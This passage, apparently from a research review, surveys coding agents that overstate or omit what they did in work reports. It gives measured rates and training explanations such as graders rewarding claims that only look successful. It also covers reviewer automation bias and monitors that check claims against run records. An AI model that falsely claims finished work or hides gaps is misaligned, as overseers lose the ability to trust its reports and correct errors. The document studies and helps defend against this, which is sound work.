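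Researchers can check a claim against the record, but to identify an omission they first have to decide what the reader needed to know. OverclaimBench makes this decision easy by asking the agent to review every file and explain the scope of its review, so the report should mention any unread file. Gong and colleagues could count descriptions that left out large changes because the diff shows how large the changes were. Yang and colleagues examined only the claims that agents made, so their 37% excludes omissions.

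None of these methods would detect the most important omission in the date change. The time-zone assumption takes up so little of the diff that a description without it would not look too short. The agent also opened the relevant files and said nothing false about time zones. To count the assumption as an omission, someone would have to read step 74 and judge that the reviewer would have wanted to know about it. Two careful people might disagree, particularly about less important assumptions.

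Models also rank differently depending on whether omissions are counted along with false claims. In OverclaimBench, Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models. But it failed to disclose the gap in another 65.9%, so its reports were misleading in about three quarters of those runs. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59.0% of its incomplete runs but disclosed the gap in all the others, which gave it the lowest rate of misleading reports.

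An agent trained or selected for accurate reports can avoid false claims by making fewer claims. Yang and colleagues suggest comparing overstated, accurate and overly cautious reports of the same work, and scoring the reports separately from the task. In their example, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places but had missed one. The best correction names the missing place and keeps the other six, because deleting the whole sentence would leave the reviewer unaware of the six tooltips that were added.

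### Complaints from users and checks by model developers

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects for points at which a developer corrected or objected to the agent. The search found 16,118 such episodes, and two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. The only more common problems were breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%).

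The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared with the 37%, which is a share of reports. The complaint data leaves out false claims that developers believed, or noticed and fixed without complaining.

Tang and colleagues also found that complaints per user message became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share of complaints about misreporting grew. The larger share doesn't show that agents became less truthful, because complaints became less frequent overall. Part of the growth also came from a shift in the sample towards command-line agents, for which misreporting made up 26.66% of complaints, compared with 20.36% for agents in code editors. The share still rose within each group, but not by a statistically significant amount. The evidence suggests that agents have improved more at writing code than at describing what they did.

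Model developers have begun to measure this too, in the system cards published with new releases. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Smyth and colleagues cite no rates from the cards, and figures from the two companies would be hard to compare unless both had used the same tasks and definitions. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it had extended its alignment testing to longer tasks and impossible ones. An agent given an impossible task can report truthfully only by admitting failure, and a longer task leaves more room for the report to differ from the work. Opus 5.5 also got the best score so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, but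 that score covers thousands of simulated scenarios of many kinds, so it doesn't measure how often the model claims to have finished work that it hasn't.

### Why agents misreport their work

The most widely discussed explanation is training. Developers train agents partly by rewarding signs of success, such as passing tests or a favourable verdict from a person or another model. On an easy task, doing the work and reporting that it is done go together, so the reward favours both. On a long or tedious task, claiming to have done the work takes far less effort than doing it. If the grader cannot tell the difference, the agent learns that confident reports are rewarded, and an agent that admits a gap may even score worse. Smyth and colleagues add a second version, in which the grader is not at fault. If the agent could finish every training task, it would never have met a case in which it could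 claim completion without achieving it. An agent that had learned only to claim completion would look reliable until it met a harder task.

OpenAI's own account of its o3 model supports the first version. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by the model to graders that had rewarded attempts that merely looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe a similar effect in a model trained to simulate the output of software tools. It learned to add assurances of success to that output, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the simulation more accurate. The OverclaimBench results also fit the first version. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If false claims came from miscounting, they should be concentrated in reviews that were almost finished.

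None of this evidence directly tests whether training pressure causes overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues say that such a test was beyond the scope of their work, and Tang and colleagues offer the explanation only as a possibility. After its diagnosis, OpenAI trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, yet the three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have helped with impossible tasks but not with tedious ones. Without results for o3 on the same test, it is unclear whether the newer models overclaim more or less than o3 did.

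Agents probably also misreport some of their work because they lose context when a harness condenses a long run, but this can't be the only cause. The files for every OverclaimBench task fit in the context window of every commercial model tested, with the largest set taking up 76% of the smallest window, yet agents still skipped files and claimed to have read them. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the language model attributed 4.30% of all complaints to lost context. But it could not determine the cause of 48.17% of the complaints about misreporting, so lost context could account for more of them than the 4.30% suggests.

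Agents can also pass on claims they never checked. An agent that delegates work to subagents usually gets back a short summary from each. If a subagent overstates what it did, the main agent may repeat the overstatement in its report. Smyth and colleagues quote a statement in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

They tested the effect of delegation in 1,200 additional runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files that the agents touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects that they reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of those that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The share of all runs with a misleading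 report still fell from 46% to about 31%, so a reviewer would be better off with the delegated reviews on average. The experiment doesn't show that unverified claims from subagents made incomplete reviews more likely to mislead. The reviews that were still incomplete may also have been the ones with the gaps that were hardest to notice, and only six of them were by Opus 5.

Some false claims seem to arise while the agent is reading. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a defective mathematical proof and asked whether it could sign off the proof. When the model approved it, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but have not established, that the model recognised a familiar argument and described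 the usual version instead of the one in the file. If they are right, neither a larger context window nor a rule that the agent must open every file would prevent such errors.

### Run length and the rate of false claims

None of these four studies breaks down its error rate by the length of the run, so they can't show whether an account of 2,000 steps is less reliable than an account of 200, but they contain a few indirect hints. Smyth and colleagues could reliably elicit false claims only with large sets of files, and they cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that agents cheat more on its hardest tasks. In Tang and colleagues' data, command-line sessions were longer than sessions in code editors, with a median of five user messages rather than three, and misreporting made up a larger share of complaints. But the two groups also used different agents for different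 tasks, and the number of user messages is a poor guide to the number of steps, because an agent can take hundreds of steps after one message. The researchers also cut the agent's turns to as little as 500 characters to fit long sessions into the model that searched them, which could have hidden more errors in the longest sessions than in short ones.

The chance of a false statement probably depends on the length of the report, while omissions also depend on the length of the run. Suppose, as a round guess, that each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independent of the others. A report with six claims then has a 26% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a report with twelve has a 46% chance. If the report stays at six claims while the run grows tenfold, the chance can stay at 26%, but omissions will increase, as they do with the ten-item summary. The chance of a false claim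 could still rise if the claims become broader. "Updated every caller" is a single claim, but it is harder to get right for 140 callers than for 14.

Yang and colleagues' data could provide a first answer without a new experiment. Each of their 435 reports comes from a recorded session, so researchers could count the agent's steps before each report and compare the error rates of short and long runs. Longer runs tend to involve harder tasks, so this comparison would mix the effects of length and difficulty. OverclaimBench could separate them by giving agents the same kind of review with 50, 200 and 800 files, and the same defects in each.

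## How reviewers come to rely on agents' reports

An unfaithful claim in a work report does little harm if the reviewer checks it. But people tend to check a little less after each report that turns out to be right, often without deciding to. By the time a report is badly wrong, they may have lost some of the knowledge they need to notice the error.

### How reliance builds up

The reviewer of the date change reads the agent's report first, then checks its three claims, about the new format, the callers and the tests. Everything she looks at agrees with the report, so she approves the change. Nothing in the report leads her to ask how the agent treated old appointments or whether it missed a caller.

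Psychologists call this automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People in aviation and monitoring jobs have acted on wrong advice from automated systems and missed problems the systems did not flag. The reviewer makes both mistakes by accepting "updated every caller" and never thinking about time zones.

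Fluent writing probably makes reviewers rely more on agents' reports. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the smooth explanations that language models attach to their answers make those answers seem more credible. But *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. Links to evidence might therefore keep a fluent report from misleading the reviewer. An unchecked description could also affect later work. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in a proposed system, where an agent links a small interface change to the wrong issue and the change's author approves the link. Other agents may then summarize the change incorrectly and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise.

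Then, if the next 20 reports are accurate, each check takes a few minutes and finds nothing, so checking starts to look like a waste. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained automation bias by how people direct their limited attention. People skip independent checks most when they have a lot else to think about, as a reviewer with a long queue does. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, describes mixed evidence on whether other factors, such as inexperience and time pressure, make the bias worse.

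Finally, the reviewer loses practice and context because the agent now does the work. She writes less date-handling code, so she is less likely to think of the midnight case. She also no longer spends hours in the booking system, where she would have come across records from two time zones.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation*. She pointed out that designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then ask the same operators to supervise the automatic system and take over when it fails. The operators are left with the hardest part of the job, without the routine work that kept them competent.

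Bainbridge gave several reasons why operators would be bad at supervising automated plants. Even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

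Acquiring context also takes time. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly has to act with very little information. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, which a silent defect in an agent's code does not do.

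Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. But she didn't conclude that people should check everything. She cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

Strauch, in a later article also called *Ironies of Automation*, credits Bainbridge with foreseeing problems that later caused incidents and accidents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* is more cautious about applying her argument to code review, because her evidence is industrial and predates modern AI. Her argument about lost skill and context probably transfers best. Her argument about vigilance fits less well, because a code reviewer, unlike an operator facing a failing reactor, can stop, reread the record and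 take another hour.

### What developers say they do

Developers describe several of these habits. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before a run, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result afterwards. They discussed reviewing the result more than any other kind of oversight. They rarely watched a run live, and most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning.

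One likely reason is that they divided their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. A developer who hands over a task that takes several hours might behave differently, but the interviews suggest that live monitoring would be difficult. Some participants suspected trouble only when a run took unusually long. One found that correcting an agent partway through seldom worked, so they stopped it and started again.

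For review afterwards, the developers had four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's reasons and its summary of changes for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar.

One participant described reading the summary at the end of a run and judging that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". This check compares one part of the agent's account with another, so it would not expose the missed billing export. Another participant had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". People who rely on an agent because they don't know the subject are also the least able to notice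 its mistakes. A third participant gave the same prompt to two agents and had more confidence when they agreed, which helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

Developers also found careful review harder when they were less familiar with the code. One spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the agent's code to change something as small as a font size. Each correction also required another full review, because the agent might have changed other things while fixing the problem.

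The developers checked some work more closely than the rest. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would expect an explanation of how it worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of work, not laziness. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, and practice elsewhere may differ because most of the participants worked at one well-resourced company.

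### Looking busy and missing the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how often people catch an agent's errors. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake and after a system had proved reliable. One had examined the AI's work at first and later decided, "I can offload this. Let it do it." Some reduced their checking deliberately, while others realised they were checking less only when something went wrong, such as when the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Participants could also stay busy without examining anything, by approving actions or repeatedly asking the AI to fix whatever had failed.

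The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. An agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, test it and question the agent. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the supplied checks. In the remaining two the checks failed, and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to get the checks to pass before handing over their work, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

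Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Their average confidence that the solution met every requirement was 4.13 out of 5, and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues say that participants readily identified the visible failures, as one would expect when failed checks block the handover. They report a detection rate and average confidence only for the silent defects, so their figures can't show whether participants were less confident in defective code than in correct code.

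In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but much of this extra checking could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code would not necessarily expose this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The table shows how far participants got.

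| What happened in the task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The participant made only generic checks | 23 |
| The participant tested a relevant risk, but not the one with the defect | 5 |
| A test revealed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
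| The participant fixed the defect in another way, such as by reading and editing the code | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants had not tested anything specific to the task. A reviewer could likewise approve the date change after rerunning the tests and opening a few files, without ever booking an appointment near midnight. She would still remember, correctly, that she had checked the work.

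Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better sign of whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 when participants caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect, compared with 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

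Failures made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that a single success can restore trust. It matches what Bainbridge wrote about operators who stop monitoring a system that has worked acceptably for a long time.

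Feedback had a larger effect. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement may come from practice or suspicion, and one participant concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions". Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

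More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed, which fits the argument about fading skill. However, the study compared different people and did not track anyone's skills over time.

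The experiment tests how people oversee an agent's output in general, not how they respond to summaries. The researchers did not compare detailed reports with short ones or honest reports with false ones, so the 39% rate doesn't show whether reports help. The rate also depends heavily on which defects they chose, since participants caught one in 8% of tasks and another in 75%. Some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Still, the combination of active checking and misplaced confidence resembles the Magentic-UI studies, in which people who accepted wrong answers were more confident with the condensed account.

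### Approval habits over time

Records from real work cover much longer periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%.

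Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop approving every action and instead step in when something needs correcting. It argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users were still paying some attention. But only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. Nobody measured whether users interrupted when the agent was making a serious mistake. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more to begin with.

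Anthropic published stronger evidence of habitual approval in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this "approval fatigue".

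These figures come from a company arguing for its own product, and the testers had little at stake in a test environment. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures describe different people. The figures are still useful for choosing checkpoints. Permission requests are small, frequent and almost always harmless, whereas a plan is a substantial document that arrives less often. A work report at the end of a run is more like a plan, so reviewers may read it more carefully than a permission request. Users who reject a plan haven't necessarily found an error in it, though, since they may prefer another approach.

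*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest long-term evidence on finished work. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public projects, covering 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

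Yu and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. The typical size of a pull request hardly changed, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. The approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards everyone. But the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. They interpret the drop in comments as fading scrutiny, but reviewers would also comment less if the code had fewer faults. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because of longer queues than longer reading.

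A follow-up on the same data weakens the case for fading scrutiny a little further. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) confirmed the rise in approvals but found no steady decline in the variety, information content, technical detail or usefulness of the comments that reviewers still wrote. Average comment length stayed at about 18 words. Individual reviewers' comments changed, but not in a common direction. There is therefore good evidence that people approve more of an agent's work over time, but only suggestive evidence that they inspect it less carefully.

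### When checking less makes sense

Some of this decline in checking may be reasonable. If an agent's reports are usually accurate and an error would do little harm, a reviewer wastes her time by checking every claim. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly say that people need to know when closer checking is necessary, not to be vigilant all the time.

A simple illustration shows when the argument holds. Let e be the share of reports that contain an error, c the share of reports that the reviewer checks, and h the chance that a check finds an error if there is one. The share of reports with an undetected error is then

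u = e(1 − c·h)

Suppose h is 0.7, a round guess, and e starts at 37%, the share of real coding reports that contained an unfaithful claim in the study by Yang and colleagues. The reviewer checks 80% of reports at first and 10% once she trusts the agent. The last column, e·c·h, shows how many errors she finds.

| Agent and reviewer | Reports with an error | Reports checked | Undetected errors | Errors found |
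|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, careful reviewer | 37% | 80% | 16% | 21% |
| Better agent, trusting reviewer | 20% | 10% | 19% | 1.4% |
| Much better agent, trusting reviewer | 10% | 10% | 9% | 0.7% |

When the agent makes almost half as many errors, the reviewer ends up with slightly more undetected errors, because she has nearly stopped checking. If the error rate falls to 10%, she ends up with fewer than before, even though she checks so little. At an error rate of about 17.5%, she ends up with the same number as before.

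The result also depends on how good her checks were. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who went beyond the required checks fixed the silent defect 43% of the time. If h is 0.43, undetected errors fall from 24% to 19% in the first two rows, because the better agent more than makes up for the reduced checking. In this example, checking less raises undetected errors only if a check succeeds more than about 62% of the time. A reviewer who only reruns the existing tests may lose little by stopping, because she was not catching much before.

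A check is worth making if e·h·L is greater than v, where L is the time lost to an undetected error and v is the time one check takes. If a check takes four minutes and 20% of reports contain an error, it is worth making when an undetected error would waste more than about 29 minutes. With an error rate of 10%, the threshold is 57 minutes. By this measure, it is sensible to skip checks on a throwaway prototype but not on the date change, because the clinics would lose far more than an hour if patients arrived on the wrong day.

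The harder problem is that the reviewer doesn't know e. She sees only the errors she finds, and in the table these fall from 21 per 100 reports to between one and two. To her, the agent would seem about 15 times more reliable, though its error rate had fallen by less than half. That would seem to justify checking even less. Some of the errors she misses will show up as bugs, but perhaps months later, when nobody connects them with the report.

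She could correct for this by choosing the 10% she checks at random and dividing the rate of errors she finds by c·h, which gives 1.4% ÷ 0.07 = 20%. But she would find only one or two errors per 100 reports on average, too few to distinguish an error rate of 20% from one of 10%. She would need several hundred reports, and the agent might have changed by then.

Reviewers who have lost skill find it harder to return to effective checking. Suppose 20% of reports contain an error and, after a serious failure, a reviewer goes back to checking 80% of all reports. If she still catches 70% of the errors in the reports she checks, about 9% of all reports will have an undetected error. If lack of practice has reduced her catch rate to 40%, about 14% will.

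## Checking reports against the record of the run

A reviewer who checks few reports and is out of practice catches more errors if something shows her where to look. A second model can read the whole run, a program can link statements in the report to steps in the run, and failing tests can point to errors. The date change is a hard case for any of these methods because it has three very different problems: the claim "updated every caller" contradicts the record, the report leaves out the time-zone assumption, and the midnight error left no trace in the run.

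### A second model that checks each claim

Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in over a third of the reports they sampled and built a tool, FaithDetector, to detect such claims. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and takes a complete work report and everything in the trajectory before it. It picks out the claims that the record could support or contradict, labels each one faithful or unfaithful, and gives a reason and the passage it relied on. Its instructions follow the four categories of false claim that the team had already found.

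For comparison, the team gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report. They ran both methods on 419 reports and could score 2,356 claims from 409 of them against people's judgments.

F1 combines precision P (the share of flags that are right) and recall R (the share of unfaithful claims flagged) as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones, so both types count equally even though unfaithful claims are rarer.

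| Measure | Plain question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, unfaithful claims | 78.75% | 90.93% |
| Recall, unfaithful claims | 59.71% | 86.98% |
| F1, unfaithful claims | 67.92% | 88.91% |
| F1, faithful claims | 92.93% | 97.21% |
| Macro-F1 | 80.42% | 93.06% |

A reviewer cares more about how many unfaithful claims get past the detector than about its macro-F1. One hundred reports with the same mix of claims would contain about 576 claims, of which about 118 would be unfaithful at the published rates. The table compares the methods on these 100 reports. Its times use the review-time formula's guess of four minutes per check and assume that the reviewer's own checks never fail.

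| Per 100 reports | Check every claim | Plain question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to check | 576 | 89 | 113 |
| Unfaithful claims found | 118 | 70 | 103 |
| False alarms | 0 | 19 | 10 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 0 | 48 | 15 |
| Reviewer's time | 38 hours | 6 hours | 7.5 hours |

With FaithDetector, the reviewer spends about four and a half minutes per report on checks, and at least 85 of the 100 reports have no false claim that the detector missed. Up to 15 could still contain one, even if they have no flags, and she can't tell which ones.

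Unlike the plain question, the detector caught a report that described "infinite scroll" on a page that had a button for loading more items. But it also made understandable mistakes. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent never looked at the file afterwards. The human judges had accepted the claim because the file hadn't existed before the command, and the command normally creates it.

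Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. They also left out claims they could not settle from the records, which are likely to be the hardest for a reviewer too. They don't report the running cost, but it should rise with the length of the run because the model has to search the trajectory for every report. The reviewer's time need not rise with it. In the date change, the detector could catch "updated every caller" by comparing it with the list at step 112. It would not report the time-zone assumption, because it checks only claims the report makes.

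The second model also has to receive the whole record, and software can fail to deliver it without anyone noticing. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had Claude and Codex review each other's finished work. The median review took 118 seconds with Claude and 25 with Codex. A Claude model judged that 8 of the 20 reviewed answers drew at least one finding that mattered. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

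An audit then exposed a defect in Xu and Chen's software. The software counted a review as complete even if it had delivered only part of the material, as long as the reviewing model reported no problems. They reproduced the fault by delivering 1% of the text, half of it, and all but the last character. Later they found that the software also counted reviews whose process had crashed after printing a verdict. It had not recorded how each process ended, so they could not tell which earlier reviews this affected, and they excluded 27 records from their main analysis. A run of several million tokens will not fit into a model's context window, so a verdict of "no problems found" means little without a log of how much the model read.

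### Links that a program builds

Sun and colleagues tried to make the record easier to read by organising it first. A program builds their Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph without calling a model. It cuts the record into evidence units, such as a tool call with its result, and gives each an identifier and its source location. It then groups the units into behaviours, which in a trajectory join a demand, the agent's action and the response. Behaviours that belong to the same task form a scope, and arrows connect scopes where the record shows an explicit relation.

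A second program turns the graph into text, with the behaviours of each scope in their original order and the latest scope marked as current. A model that Sun and colleagues call the monitor reads this text and lists the decisions that the user should verify, with the identifiers of the evidence. If X is the record, Q the requirements, G the graph, V the text and Y the findings, then

G = F(X), V = P(G, Q), Y = M(Q, V)

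For trajectories, the monitor is the only part that uses a model. A program can trace every valid identifier the monitor cites back to the original step, but it can't do that with a sentence in a summary. However, the monitor chooses which identifiers to cite, so a link can lead to a real step that does not support the finding.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors on AgentMonBench, which has three parts of 100 examples each. In SpecGAP, they deleted 484 conditions from documents describing software projects, and the monitor had to find which of the code's behaviours the documents no longer specified. In SilentSwap, they put five altered behaviours into each project, all of which pass the existing tests. FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor sees the record up to the objection and has to find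 that decision.

The table gives the best score from any of the eight models, first with the ordinary record or code and then with the graph. Scores run from 0 to 1. Those in the first, third and fifth rows are averages of grades from two judge models, and fixed rules produce the others.

| Test | What the score measures | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Semantic F1, how well the monitor identifies the deleted conditions | 0.494 | 0.558 |
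| SpecGAP | Localization F1, how well it points to the code behind them | 0.501 | 0.603 |
| SilentSwap | Change correctness, how well it understands what changed | 0.690 | 0.730 |
| SilentSwap | Localization score, how far the lines it cites overlap with the altered lines | 0.560 | 0.708 |
| FeedbackTrace | Verification point alignment, how closely its finding agrees with the decision the user objected to | 0.513 | 0.518 |
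| FeedbackTrace | Evidence hit rate, the share of sessions in which it cites at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.55 | 0.61 |

FeedbackTrace comes closest to what a reviewer needs. The best monitors surfaced only about half of what users later objected to, though this is a rough reading of the top alignment score, 0.518, which is an average grade and not a count of decisions. Even with the graph, they cited none of the correct evidence in 39% of sessions. The graph raised the hit rate of all eight models and the alignment of seven, but the gains in finding evidence were mostly larger than the gains in understanding it. A monitor might take the reviewer to step 74 without explaining why the choice of time zone matters to a company with clinics in two zones.

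The graph also recovered part of the performance that monitors lose on longer records. Sun and colleagues split the examples into thirds by length and averaged the results of three models. Without the graph, the hit rate in FeedbackTrace fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest third (around 9,000 tokens) and the longest (around 86,000). The graph added 11 percentage points in the longest third, less than half of the drop. In SilentSwap, the localization score fell from 0.557 to 0.429, and the graph added 0.115. The graph did better in all nine comparisons. But each third contained different tasks, so length may not be the only cause of the decline, and the runs that most need condensing are much longer than 86,000 tokens.

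The team also built the graph into Codex and tried it on five research tasks adapted from known problems. In one, the plan named accuracy and recall as measures of success without saying which had priority. Codex asked the user, who chose accuracy. In another, it disclosed that a check of an outside service had passed using a stored response, so nobody had tested the live connection. Without the graph and its review instructions, Codex disclosed none of the five problems. Five chosen cases can't establish a rate, but a similar question before the work started would have settled the time zone of the old appointments.

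### Weaker reviewers and better evidence

A reviewer still has to judge the findings. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined what evidence makes that judgment reliable when the reviewer is an AI model. They collected 411 real traces of agents trying to fix reported software problems and ran each project's official tests to learn which patches (sets of code changes) worked. Six models, all smaller or older than the main agent, GPT-5.4, had to accept a patch, reject it or answer that they were uncertain.

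In the core group of 154 GPT-5.4 traces, 101 were defective, and in 76 of these the agent had left something out. One task required the web framework Django to reject any value other than true or false for a certain search option. The agent added a check that the value was in (True, False), but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still got through. The patch changed the right code and included a test, so a person reading it would have had little reason to object.

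Neither the patch alone nor the full trace helped reviewers much. Given only the patch, the smallest reviewer accepted all nine omissions in a preliminary set, and GPT-4.1 caught 27%. Given the full trace, one mid-sized reviewer caught only 17%. Guo and colleagues then organised the changed code, the requirements and a list of possibly missing work into a package, without checking any of it. With this package, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defects in the preliminary set but also rejected 86% of the good patches, so the package had mostly made it more likely to reject any patch.

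The reviewers improved when the evidence included the official test results. The table covers 122 further traces, 90 defective and 32 good. The number in brackets is the model's size in billions of parameters, where Guo and colleagues give it.

| Reviewer | Defects caught, unchecked package | Good patches rejected, unchecked package | Defects caught, official results | Good patches rejected, official results |
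|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Larger reviewer models did not consistently judge better. Guo and colleagues attribute the gains to what they call groundability, whether an independent check can answer the disputed question. But the official tests also determined which patches counted as correct, so these reviewers only had to read the answer. The researchers present the result as an upper bound. Some small models still misread the answer, writing that the tests had failed while citing evidence that they had passed. A program should therefore act on a clear result directly, without asking a small model to interpret it.

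Reviewers of new work have no official tests to consult. Guo and colleagues measured how close automatic checks can come with a procedure of four stages:

- Reject the submission if the agent changed nothing.
- Reject it if the patch itself causes an error that a program can detect without running the code.
- Have a model write a test, and keep the test only if it fails on the original code. Accept the patch if the test now passes, and reject it if the test still fails.
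- Send everything else to the smallest reviewer, which votes five times and can still answer that it is uncertain.

The procedure reached a decision on 89% of 121 new traces. It caught 76% of the defects but also rejected 66% of the good patches. The automatic stages settled only 36 traces, and the other 85 went to the reviewer, which produced 19 of the 21 false rejections. A human team that relied on this procedure would spend much of its time recovering good patches that had been wrongly rejected.

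The generated tests were more useful for rejecting patches than for accepting them. When a test still failed after the patch, rejecting the patch was right 82% of the time. Accepting a patch because its test passed was right only 30% of the time, which is barely better than accepting every patch, since about 26% of the patches in the set were good.

### What a passing test leaves open

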